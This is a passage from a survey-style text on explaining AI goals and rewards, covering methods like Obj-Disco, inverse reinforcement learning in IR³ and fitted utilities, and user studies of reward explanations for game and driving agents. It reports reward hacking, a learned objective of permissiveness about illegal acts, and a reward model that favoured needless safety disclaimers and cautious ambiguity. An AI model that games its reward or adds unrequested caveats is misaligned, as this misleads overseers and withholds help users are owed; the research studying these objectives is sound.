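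r(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

r_φ is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the language model before this training. The second term penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a response scores 2 and training has made it four times as likely, then with β = 0.1 the reward is 2 − 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 1.86.

The car's reward function was the only part of the system that a person could read. With a language model, a developer can look up the score of any response but not the reason for it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this opacity as a problem both for understanding the resulting model and for its safety.

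Several methods try to put a language model's goals into words or numbers. They start from different data, which limits what each can explain:

| Method | Data | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Named objectives | The reward for each response | The training signal |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Responses from before and after training | How training changed the model |
| Fitted utilities | Answers to forced choices | The model's stated choices |
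| Goal-directedness tests | Actions and internal activity during a task | The resulting model, in that task |

### Building a reward from named objectives

Developers can avoid an opaque reward by building the reward from named parts. In some experiments for *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) trained a model to summarise online posts with a reward that averaged three scores, for thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. A second language model gave each score. The paper also cites reward models by other groups that replace the usual single score with several, which makes the trade-offs between objectives visible. Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, used 23 rules written in plain language.

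As in reward decomposition, the designer has to choose the parts before training. The names are also only as reliable as the judge, since "clarity" means whatever the judge scores highly for clarity. When Chen and colleagues asked 15 people to score responses against written objectives, their scores correlated with the model's at only about 0.50.

### Finding objectives in an existing reward

Obj-Disco, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, looks for named objectives in a reward that nobody built that way. It needs the reward for each response and several copies of the language model saved during training, called checkpoints. It works as follows:

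1. The system draws 100 prompts, collects a response to each from every checkpoint and records the rewards.
2. It selects the 25 prompts whose rewards its current list of objectives explains worst. The list starts empty.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, reads how the responses changed during training, three prompts at a time. For each batch it proposes two objectives, each a phrase of at most ten words.
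4. A judge model scores the responses on every proposed objective. The system fits weights to the earlier checkpoints and picks the objective that most improves its prediction of the rewards at the last one.
5. It rejects that objective if a panel of judge models, working from the description, gives scores that differ too much, or if the scores don't follow a predictable trend over training.
6. It repeats the process until the list reaches the length that the user chose.

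The result is a weighted sum:

r_φ(x, y) ≈ w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

In one run, the system analysed a reward model meant to promote helpfulness. It gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Unlike the parts in reward decomposition, these weights are estimates and leave some of the reward unexplained.

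Such a list can show differences that the scores alone would not. Chen and colleagues compared two reward models from the same family, both meant to capture general quality in dialogue. The list for the larger model included refusing unethical requests, while the list for the smaller one included being cautiously ambiguous about controversial topics and adding safety disclaimers.

To test the lists, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the discovered objectives. These models consistently earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly. The group describes this as capturing over 90% of the reward's behaviour, which overstates the result, because the calculation does not subtract what the model earned before training and a different set of objectives could lead to similar scores.

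Obj-Disco's results varied across repeated runs. It listed a harmful objective in 20 of 34 runs (58.8%) on the helpfulness reward model, so a developer who ran it once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. Asking a language model for the whole list at once never produced a harmful objective. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives produced one in 44.1% of runs, and the difference between this and Obj-Disco could be due to chance. Runs of Obj-Disco can also give opposing results. One found that training increased permissiveness about illegal acts, while another found that it reduced explicit endorsement of them.

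In one case, the group replaced a harmful objective with its opposite and retrained the model. They then ran the diagnostic tool ten more times and found no harmful objective. Ten misses in a row would have been very unlikely if the objective had remained as easy to detect as before, but this check was not independent of the original diagnosis, since both used the same tool.

### Whether people recognise the objectives

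Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with examples of how responses changed during training. Chen and colleagues tested these examples on 20 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants made 400 judgements, half with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and half with random ones. For each judgement, they saw how the responses to four prompts changed and picked one of four descriptions of the trend.

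| Examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen by Obj-Disco | 39.9% (±6.5 points) |
| Chosen at random | 25.5% (±5.8 points) |
| Guessing | 25% |

Choosing the examples carefully helped, but people still picked the wrong description six times out of ten. The task may have been unusually hard, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong descriptions after reading the same responses, and some of them may have fitted those responses too. The study measured how well examples convey an objective, but that objective could still differ from the actual reward.

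In another study, 16 participants made 480 judgements in total, each time reading a response from the original trained model and choosing the most similar of four others. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on objectives that a language model had proposed all at once and 20.6% for the model before training. This is modest evidence that training on Obj-Disco's objectives reproduces the effects of the original training.

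Obj-Disco mainly explains the training signal. It does require each objective to show a trend in the model's responses, so it won't list something the reward favours but the model never learned. But a language model could behave differently on prompts unlike those in training, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Most outsiders also can't use the method, since companies rarely publish checkpoints or rewards.

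### Recovering a reward from the tuned model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a model's rewards from its responses. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests this method in a case where the original reward is known. The study trains a reward model to score how toxic a comment is, tunes a language model with it, and infers a reward from the tuned model. Comparing the two rewards shows which properties of the original the inferred one captures.

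*IR³* (2026) aims to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend. It infers a reward from the difference between the tuned model and the model before tuning, called the base model:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model refuses a certain request 30% of the time and complies 70%, while the tuned model refuses 60% and complies 40%. The inferred reward is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 for refusing and log(0.4/0.7) = −0.56 for complying. Adding the same number to both rewards would leave the tuned model's probabilities unchanged, so only the gap of 1.25 is meaningful.

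Real prompts have far too many possible responses to calculate Z(x). *IR³* therefore trains a network to pick out one response from the tuned model among several from the base model:

P(response i is from the tuned model) = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out. The network learns to score responses, and its scores are the inferred reward.

The assumed link between reward and behaviour is better justified here than for most agents, because the policy that maximises the training reward given earlier has exactly this form, with R equal to r_φ/β plus a constant for each prompt. Real training may not reach that policy, but R would then still describe what tuning did to the model, including habits that the reward model never favoured. R is therefore more informative about the resulting model than a list of objectives fitted to the reward.

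The inferred reward still covers only what tuning changed. If the base model already flattered users and tuning didn't affect this, flattery would get no credit in the inferred reward, however common it was. The inferred reward is also not unique, as *IR³* acknowledges, and it is another opaque network.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a language model's values in its answers to questions. They showed it pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which it would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and averaged the answers.

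They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with variance σ², which leads to a formula for how often the model should choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average utilities are 1.5 and 0.5 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. The 500 outcomes in the study form 124,750 pairs, so the procedure concentrates on comparisons likely to be informative.

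Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 23 models. The largest models made circular choices, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1% of sampled triples. Utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

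The most striking results were exchange rates between human lives. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The group worked this out from a curve fitted for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives saved. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). A gap of 2.3a between the curves therefore becomes a tenfold difference in the value of a life, so the ratio can sound more extreme than the choices used to calculate it.

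Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but their direct evidence is how the models answer when asked to choose. The utility fitted to those answers is also not the training reward, and they caution against confusing the two.

### Whether the preferences depend on the wording

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when given a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in 100% of comparisons. In separate tests on survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options or changing the form of the reply often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between human populations.

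Mazeika and colleagues had themselves tested the effect of wording by asking the questions in seven languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside software logs. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed strongly correlated across these versions. They also found that some models always answer "A", or always "B", when comparing certain outcomes. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders of the options turns it into a 50% preference. Averaging made the utilities fit better, which supports their interpretation.

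These checks show that the rankings are not just noise, but the model still had to pick one option in all of them. A model that treats two countries as equal could break ties the same way each time, and the method would record this as a preference. The neutral answer doesn't prove that the model would treat them equally in practice either, since it may only have learned to say that all lives have equal value.

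Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices remain consistent when an outcome gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. Models should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, but across 16 model configurations only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard. When models compared the versions directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the versions were clear enough.

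The standard is strict, because each win rate comes from 20 trials and one extra loss at the wrong point can make a sequence fail. A version's desirability still helped to predict the model's choices for about 95% of the outcomes. The choices therefore follow a real tendency, but not the consistent ranking that a single utility function implies.

Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not improve steadily with model size, unlike in *Utility Engineering*. Letting a model reason before answering often helped more than size did. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning. However, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

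### Whether the preferences affect what a model does

If a utility works like a goal, a model should put more effort into a task when success would bring about an outcome with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared pairs of results without seeing the promised outcome.

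| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first result won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome vs low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well vs no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. One objection is that the models could tell the sponsor was fictional. A reply in an online discussion of the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, is that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

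This result concerns the quality of written work, and other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, although effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *AI Wellbeing* reports that, when they have the chance, models try to end experiences that its measures class as bad. A fitted utility is therefore good evidence of how a model will answer similar questions, but whether it guides other behaviour needs to be tested separately.

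### Comparing behaviour with internal representations

Researchers can also look for preferences and goals in a network's internal activity by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular quantity from that activity. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted utilities to a network's choices among 10,000 tasks and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On a test set, the predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.86. The network's activity therefore contains information about its choices, although the probe's accuracy alone does not show that this information causes them.

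Arghal and colleagues combined probes with a test of behaviour. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves it equally difficult, made no significant difference. We would expect these results from an agent that pursues the goal with limited skill. Testing whether a model pursues a goal it was given, as this experiment does, is easier than discovering an unknown goal.

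A wrong move could mean either that the model was not pursuing the goal or that it had misread the grid. To tell which, the group trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the network's activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal close to its true position but often missed walls. The group then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed map.

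On average, 82.5% of moves were the best ones according to the map, while about 87% were the best ones in the real grid. Among moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, so many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But some would match by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The map accounted for more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

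Arghal and colleagues used another probe to predict the model's planned moves from its internal activity. With activity from after the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with activity from before the reasoning, though it still got only about 7% of five-move sequences entirely right. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the activity represents from the overall layout towards the next step.

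To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers replaced part of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes read the map had no effect on the network's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the network processes the grid or just before it outputs a move. The reconstructed map may therefore be a by-product of the process that chooses the moves.

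## Whether reward explanations help people understand and predict an agent

Researchers seldom test explanations of reinforcement learning agents on people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed, as reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). Saulières counted more papers and found nearly the same proportion. The main studies of reward explanations recruited people with little or no training in AI, so the results apply better to ordinary users than to developers.

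### What the studies measure

The studies test understanding with four kinds of task:

| Task | Source of the right answer | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the agent decides | The researchers' marking scheme | Not applicable |
| Predict the agent's next action | What the agent then does | 25% with four options, 50% with two |
| Rank the agent's priorities | The reward function, or the researchers' observations of the agent | 33% if "no preference" is an option |
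| Identify the agent's goal | The reward function from training | 25% with four goals |

Gyevnar and Towers point out that predicting an agent's next action is easy to score, but that people may guess the action without understanding the agent. They therefore recommend including a group that receives no explanation. A task also can't fairly test an explanation that gives away the answer, such as one that mentions the next action when people must predict it, or one that describes the whole goal when people must identify it.

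Ratings of understanding or satisfaction are easy to collect, but they can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed this in *Beyond Satisfaction*, using a task that involved no reinforcement learning. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. One group also read a useful explanation, for example that people with long lives should claim later because this increases their monthly payments. Another group read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The third group saw only the best age.

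In a test without any help, people's average error was 2.5 years if they had read useful explanations, 3.1 years if they had read empty ones, and 2.9 years if they had read none. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them.

People who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice session and the helpfulness of the explanations more highly, whichever kind of explanation they had read. They had seen their test results before giving these ratings, so they may have been judging their own performance. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test of it.

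Ratings and test results sometimes agree. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations that answered specific questions about a team of agents improved people's predictions and also received higher ratings than the alternative. But without a test, a researcher cannot tell whether high ratings mean that people have understood.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

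A reward decomposition chart has one bar for each component of an action's Q-value. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group also saw reward bars for every possible action, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither.

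At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts. People who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = .012; a difference this large would arise about once in 80 studies if the bars had no effect). However, some of the people who saw bars also saw saliency maps. Of the three groups with explanations, only the one that saw both did significantly better than the group with neither. The evidence for reward bars alone is therefore weaker than the combined result.

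Some of the improvement may also have come from the tutorial, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. One of the four basic concepts in the marking scheme was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars.

The tutorial can't account for another result. Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned by SARSA, so its estimates still allowed for the random attacks it made during training. After training, it appeared to attack allies only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call the exaggerated penalties "paranoia". This is good evidence that the bars can reveal something about an agent's estimates that is hard to see in its behaviour, though only about one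 in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it.

The bars did not similarly help people predict the agent's moves, and no group got better at this over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a choice that seemed odd to people, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing. Everyone who saw only reward bars wrongly predicted one of these choices, which depended on how much weight the agent gave to its own health. The saliency maps showed that weight more clearly.

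One likely reason is that participants saw the bars only after making each prediction. The bars explained a choice the agent had already made, and the next question could involve different objects or the same objects with different health. To use the bars, people had to work out from old Q-values how the network would value a new scene.

People could also have too much information. The group with both explanations wrote the best descriptions, but at three decisions it made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations answered correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. Seeing both also added more time than the bars and the maps added separately. This group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10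 for the other three groups combined.

At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues set an easier prediction task. Their 81 participants watched an agent cross a small grid to a green square, going either up or down past coloured shapes. One colour was dangerous, but the researchers didn't say which. They chose it after each person's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong. People then saw the correct route, most with an explanation, and made two more predictions in new layouts with the same dangerous colour.

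| Explanation | People who got both predictions right |
|---|---|
| A sentence about dangers and goals | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| The average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (66.7%) |
| A map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63.2%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55.0%) |

Only the difference between the sentence and no explanation was statistically significant. Guessing would get both predictions right 25% of the time, so many people seem to have learned the danger just from seeing where the agent went.

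The sentence told people that one route passed through areas influenced by, for example, "dangerous blue obstacles". This was the one fact they needed for the next two predictions. Such sentences can overstate what the underlying predictors measure, but that didn't matter here. A label saying that blue shapes were dangerous might have worked just as well, but no group in the study saw one.

When people explained their predictions, 71% of those who had read the sentences used the kind of information in them, such as the colour of a shape. The figure was 28% for the Q-values and 21% for the map. People who saw the Q-values or the map often relied on the agent's earlier behaviour, as did people with no explanation. So although the Q-values showed which route the agent preferred, most people who saw them did not use them to predict its next move.

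### Ranking an agent's priorities

Reward bars did better when researchers asked which rewards an agent prioritised. Septon, Huber and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 participants judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it had no preference.

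Some participants saw still pictures with reward bars, and others watched short videos without them. Within each group, some saw scenes that HIGHLIGHTS had picked out as important and others saw typical scenes. The bars improved people's rankings both on the motorway (p-values between .014 and .018) and in Pac-Man (p-values below .001). The bars therefore gave people more useful information for this task than the movement in the videos did.

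One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw the important scenes, 55% ranked these two rewards correctly with bars and 26% without. Among those who saw typical scenes, 44% did so with bars and 18% without. About half the participants who had bars still ranked the rewards incorrectly.

The bars were less helpful when they were almost the same height. One Pac-Man agent prioritised eating blue ghosts slightly over eating normal pills. Of the people who saw important scenes, 31% ranked the two correctly with bars and 30% without. For people who saw typical scenes, the bars appeared to help a little, as 20% ranked the two correctly with bars and 12% without.

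Another problem is how the researchers decided which answers were correct. In Pac-Man, the points for each object don't directly determine an agent's priorities. A maze contains far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts, so an agent with equal weights on all the rewards concentrates on normal pills, even though each one is worth the least. The researchers therefore determined the agents' priorities by watching several games and looking at their Q-values. The bars displayed the same kind of information, so the test partly measured whether people read it the same way the researchers did. The driving test avoids this problem because its correct answers came from the reward function.

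In both settings, the agents learned by HRA, so each bar shows how much of that reward the agent could get by pursuing it alone. This may make the bars easier to rank, because a larger weight on a reward makes its bar taller regardless of how the agent drives. The study is good evidence that people can read an agent's priorities from reward bars, but it does not show that these bars were accurate forecasts.

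Amitai and colleagues used a similar driving task to compare reward bars with COViz, the videos that show where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video clips | 31% | Not tested |
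| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the difference between COViz and reward bars could be due to chance. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice might have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and its result was almost the same.

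The scores for the separate explanations are less impressive, both below 50%. In the sample question, people judge which of two things the agent cares about more, so guessing would score 50% if those were the only possible answers. Amitai and colleagues describe both explanations as better than random, which would be right only if people could also choose a third answer, such as "no preference".

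It is also unclear why the combination worked so well. People who saw only reward bars saw them just for the action the agent chose, while people who saw the combination also saw bars for the alternative. Some of the improvement may have come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from the video. The bars and the video do provide different information, though. The bars give the reward the agent expects from changing lanes, and the video shows whether it ends up in a different lane.

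People can also learn an agent's priorities from explanations that contain no rewards. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generated slightly altered pictures of Pac-Man scenes in which the agent would choose a different action. For example, if removing a ghost from the picture makes the agent take a shorter route, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. Participants looked at five scenes for each of three agents and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to that agent's strategy. They could earn one point per agent.

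People who saw the altered pictures scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.80 for people who saw only the original scenes. This is a large improvement, especially since only 46% to 59% of such pictures led to the intended action when the researchers tested them on the three agents. A picture that fails this test may still change the right object, but not by enough to alter the agent's choice, so people can learn something true from an explanation that is partly wrong.

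Knowing an agent's priorities did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues also asked people which agent they would want to play for them if the aim was to survive longer or to score more points, and the pictures made no significant difference to their choices. To answer, people needed to understand Pac-Man as well as the agent, since an agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that stays alive for longer. An operator deciding whether to trust an agent would face the same difficulty, and an explanation of the agent's rewards alone would not resolve it.

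Huber and colleagues report that people earned about 50% of the possible points with altered pictures, though the average score they give, 1.65 out of 3, is 55%. They compare the 50% with results from two similar studies: 60% with reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues, and 37% with saliency maps in an earlier study. The studies asked different questions about different agents, so these figures don't establish which explanation is best. Reward bars require a specially trained agent, whereas researchers can make altered pictures for an agent that is already trained.

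### Identifying an agent's goal

In 2025, Towers and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

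The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. For each question, they looked at a scene and an explanation of what the agent was doing, then chose one of the four goals.

People chose the right goal 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations, 34.9% with forecasts of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence stating its next action and 22.5% with saliency maps. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The videos were also the only explanation that many people could use consistently. With them, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine with reward forecasts.

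The reward forecasts helped mainly with one goal. People identified the agent trying to lose a life in 50.5% of answers, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign could find the answer, but about half the answers were still wrong.

The forecasts should contain some clues to the other goals too. They should show a steady stream of rewards for an agent that earns 0.5 points for every step it survives, and occasional rewards for one that eats energy pills and ghosts. But to use these clues, people had to know how each goal earned points and work out what pattern of rewards would result. The forecasts came as a graph with a written description, and participants had only a short introduction to them. Towers and colleagues describe the forecasts as the most technical of the four explanations.

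The sentence about the next action seemed to help people recognise the agent that was trying to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. However, people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, although it was the correct answer in only 100. Some of the apparent success therefore came from a preference for that answer. Saliency maps misled people, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The parts of the screen that people thought mattered for each goal seem to have differed from those the network used.

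Videos had weaknesses too. People who watched them correctly identified the agent whose goal was to eat energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent whose goal was to eat dots only 40.5%. They often mistook the dot-eating agent for the other one, because an agent moving through the maze may eat both dots and pills whatever its goal.

The study probably underestimates what people could do with more training. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would simplify their descriptions if they repeated the study. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, which could mislead even a careful viewer. The study had no group without an explanation, but the sentence about the next action is close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers had suggested, and reward forecasts beat it by only about six percentage points.

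### When people are confident and wrong

Towers and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer and, after each kind of explanation, how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. Their figures make it possible to compare confidence with accuracy:

| Explanation | All answers correct | Answers given confidently | Confident answers correct | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
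|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation videos | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecasts | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Stated next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

An answer counts as confident if the person marked it "confident" or "very confident". People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the videos, although it barely helped them identify the goal. They gave reward forecasts the lowest rating for understanding, although their answers with these forecasts were the second most accurate. Ranking the explanations by people's ratings would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

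People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. When they felt very confident, they were right 60.3% of the time with videos but 20.8% of the time with the stated next action. An operator is more likely to act on a mistaken belief if an explanation has made them confident in it.

In several of the other studies, too, explanations that improved performance did not get higher ratings. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved people's rankings without increasing their confidence or satisfaction. In the first COViz study, ordinary video clips had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, and the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that people preferred the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination of COViz and reward bars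 last, even though they did best with it. One participant found it too confusing.

Huber and colleagues found a clearer conflict between satisfaction and understanding. People who saw no altered pictures were significantly more satisfied than people who saw pictures made by an older method (an average of 3.77 versus 3.20 out of 5), but they scored lower on understanding the agents (0.80 versus 1.18 points). The altered pictures had visible flaws and took effort to interpret, which may have lowered satisfaction even when people learned from them.

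The sentences tested by Alabdulkarim and colleagues were an exception, as they produced the highest accuracy and were also easy to read. People rated their understandability 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.00 for the map. Ratings may therefore be a better measure of how much effort an explanation takes than of how much people learn from it. That effort still matters, since people may ignore a helpful explanation if they find it tiring.

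### Why the results differ

Reward explanations gave clear benefits in the ranking tests, mixed results in the strategy game and small benefits in goal identification. Much of this difference comes from how closely each question matched what the explanation showed. In the ranking tests, the bars showed an amount for each reward, and people had to say which reward mattered more. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. In the strategy game, the bars showed the reasons for one move, but the question was about the next move. In the goal identification test, the forecasts showed how much reward the agent expected and when, but people had to say what the reward was for.

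A test that closely matches what an explanation displays can still show whether people can read the display, just as asking drivers how fast they are going tests whether they can read a speedometer. A good score wouldn't show that the drivers understand the engine. Likewise, the ranking studies show that people can read an agent's priorities from reward bars, but not that they can use them to predict what the agent will do.

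The value of that display also depends on who is looking. Developers usually know the reward weights already because they chose them. They would learn more from the bars in a case like Pac-Man, where the agent's priorities also depend on how many pills the maze contains. For an outsider who doesn't know the reward function, the ranking itself would be new.

The other important difference is whether people knew what the rewards were for. The bars in the driving study had labels such as "change lane", and the sentences in the grid world named the dangerous obstacles. The forecasts in the goal identification test gave the amounts and times of rewards without naming them. Names would have spoiled the test, since a label such as "expected dots" would have revealed that the agent was trying to eat dots. The score of 34.9% is therefore a poor guide to how well people would understand a forecast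 with named rewards.

None of these studies compared the same explanation with and without names. The closest comparison is in the grid world, where 18 of 21 people got both predictions right with the sentences and 14 of 21 did with the bare Q-values. That fits the idea that names help, but the difference is too small to rule out chance, and the sentences differed from the Q-values in other ways. Names are also not enough for every task. The bars in the strategy game were named, with separate labels for damage to enemies and damage to allies, but people who saw them got no better at predicting the agent's next target.

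## Whether reward explanations help people find and fix faults

In the tests of understanding, people had to say what an agent would do or which rewards it prioritised, and they could answer correctly regardless of how well the agent did its job. To check an agent, people also need a standard to compare it with. They must notice that the agent falls short, work out whether the fault lies in the reward function, the training or the policy, and then make a change that helps.

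People can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Suppose a designer sees the car pass a red light in the oncoming lane and raises the penalty for crossing the stop line from 8 to 80. The change has no effect, because the car never crosses the line on that route. Swinging out is still worth 8.1 and braking 7.29. If the designer instead leaves the penalty at 8 and extends the line across both lanes, swinging out is worth only 0.9, and a retrained car should wait for green.

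### Comparing a reward function with a person's preferences

Designers usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching the result, which is slow and expensive. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that requires no training. Someone who knows the task ranks a few trajectories from best to worst. The reward function also ranks them, by the total discounted reward that each one earns. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* then measures how well the two rankings agree:

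score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

In the paper's example, a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes once earns 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

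Changing the units of a reward function doesn't affect the score. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state. The shaped reward functions that seemed to strongly reward or penalise driving in the oncoming lane would therefore get the same score as the original.

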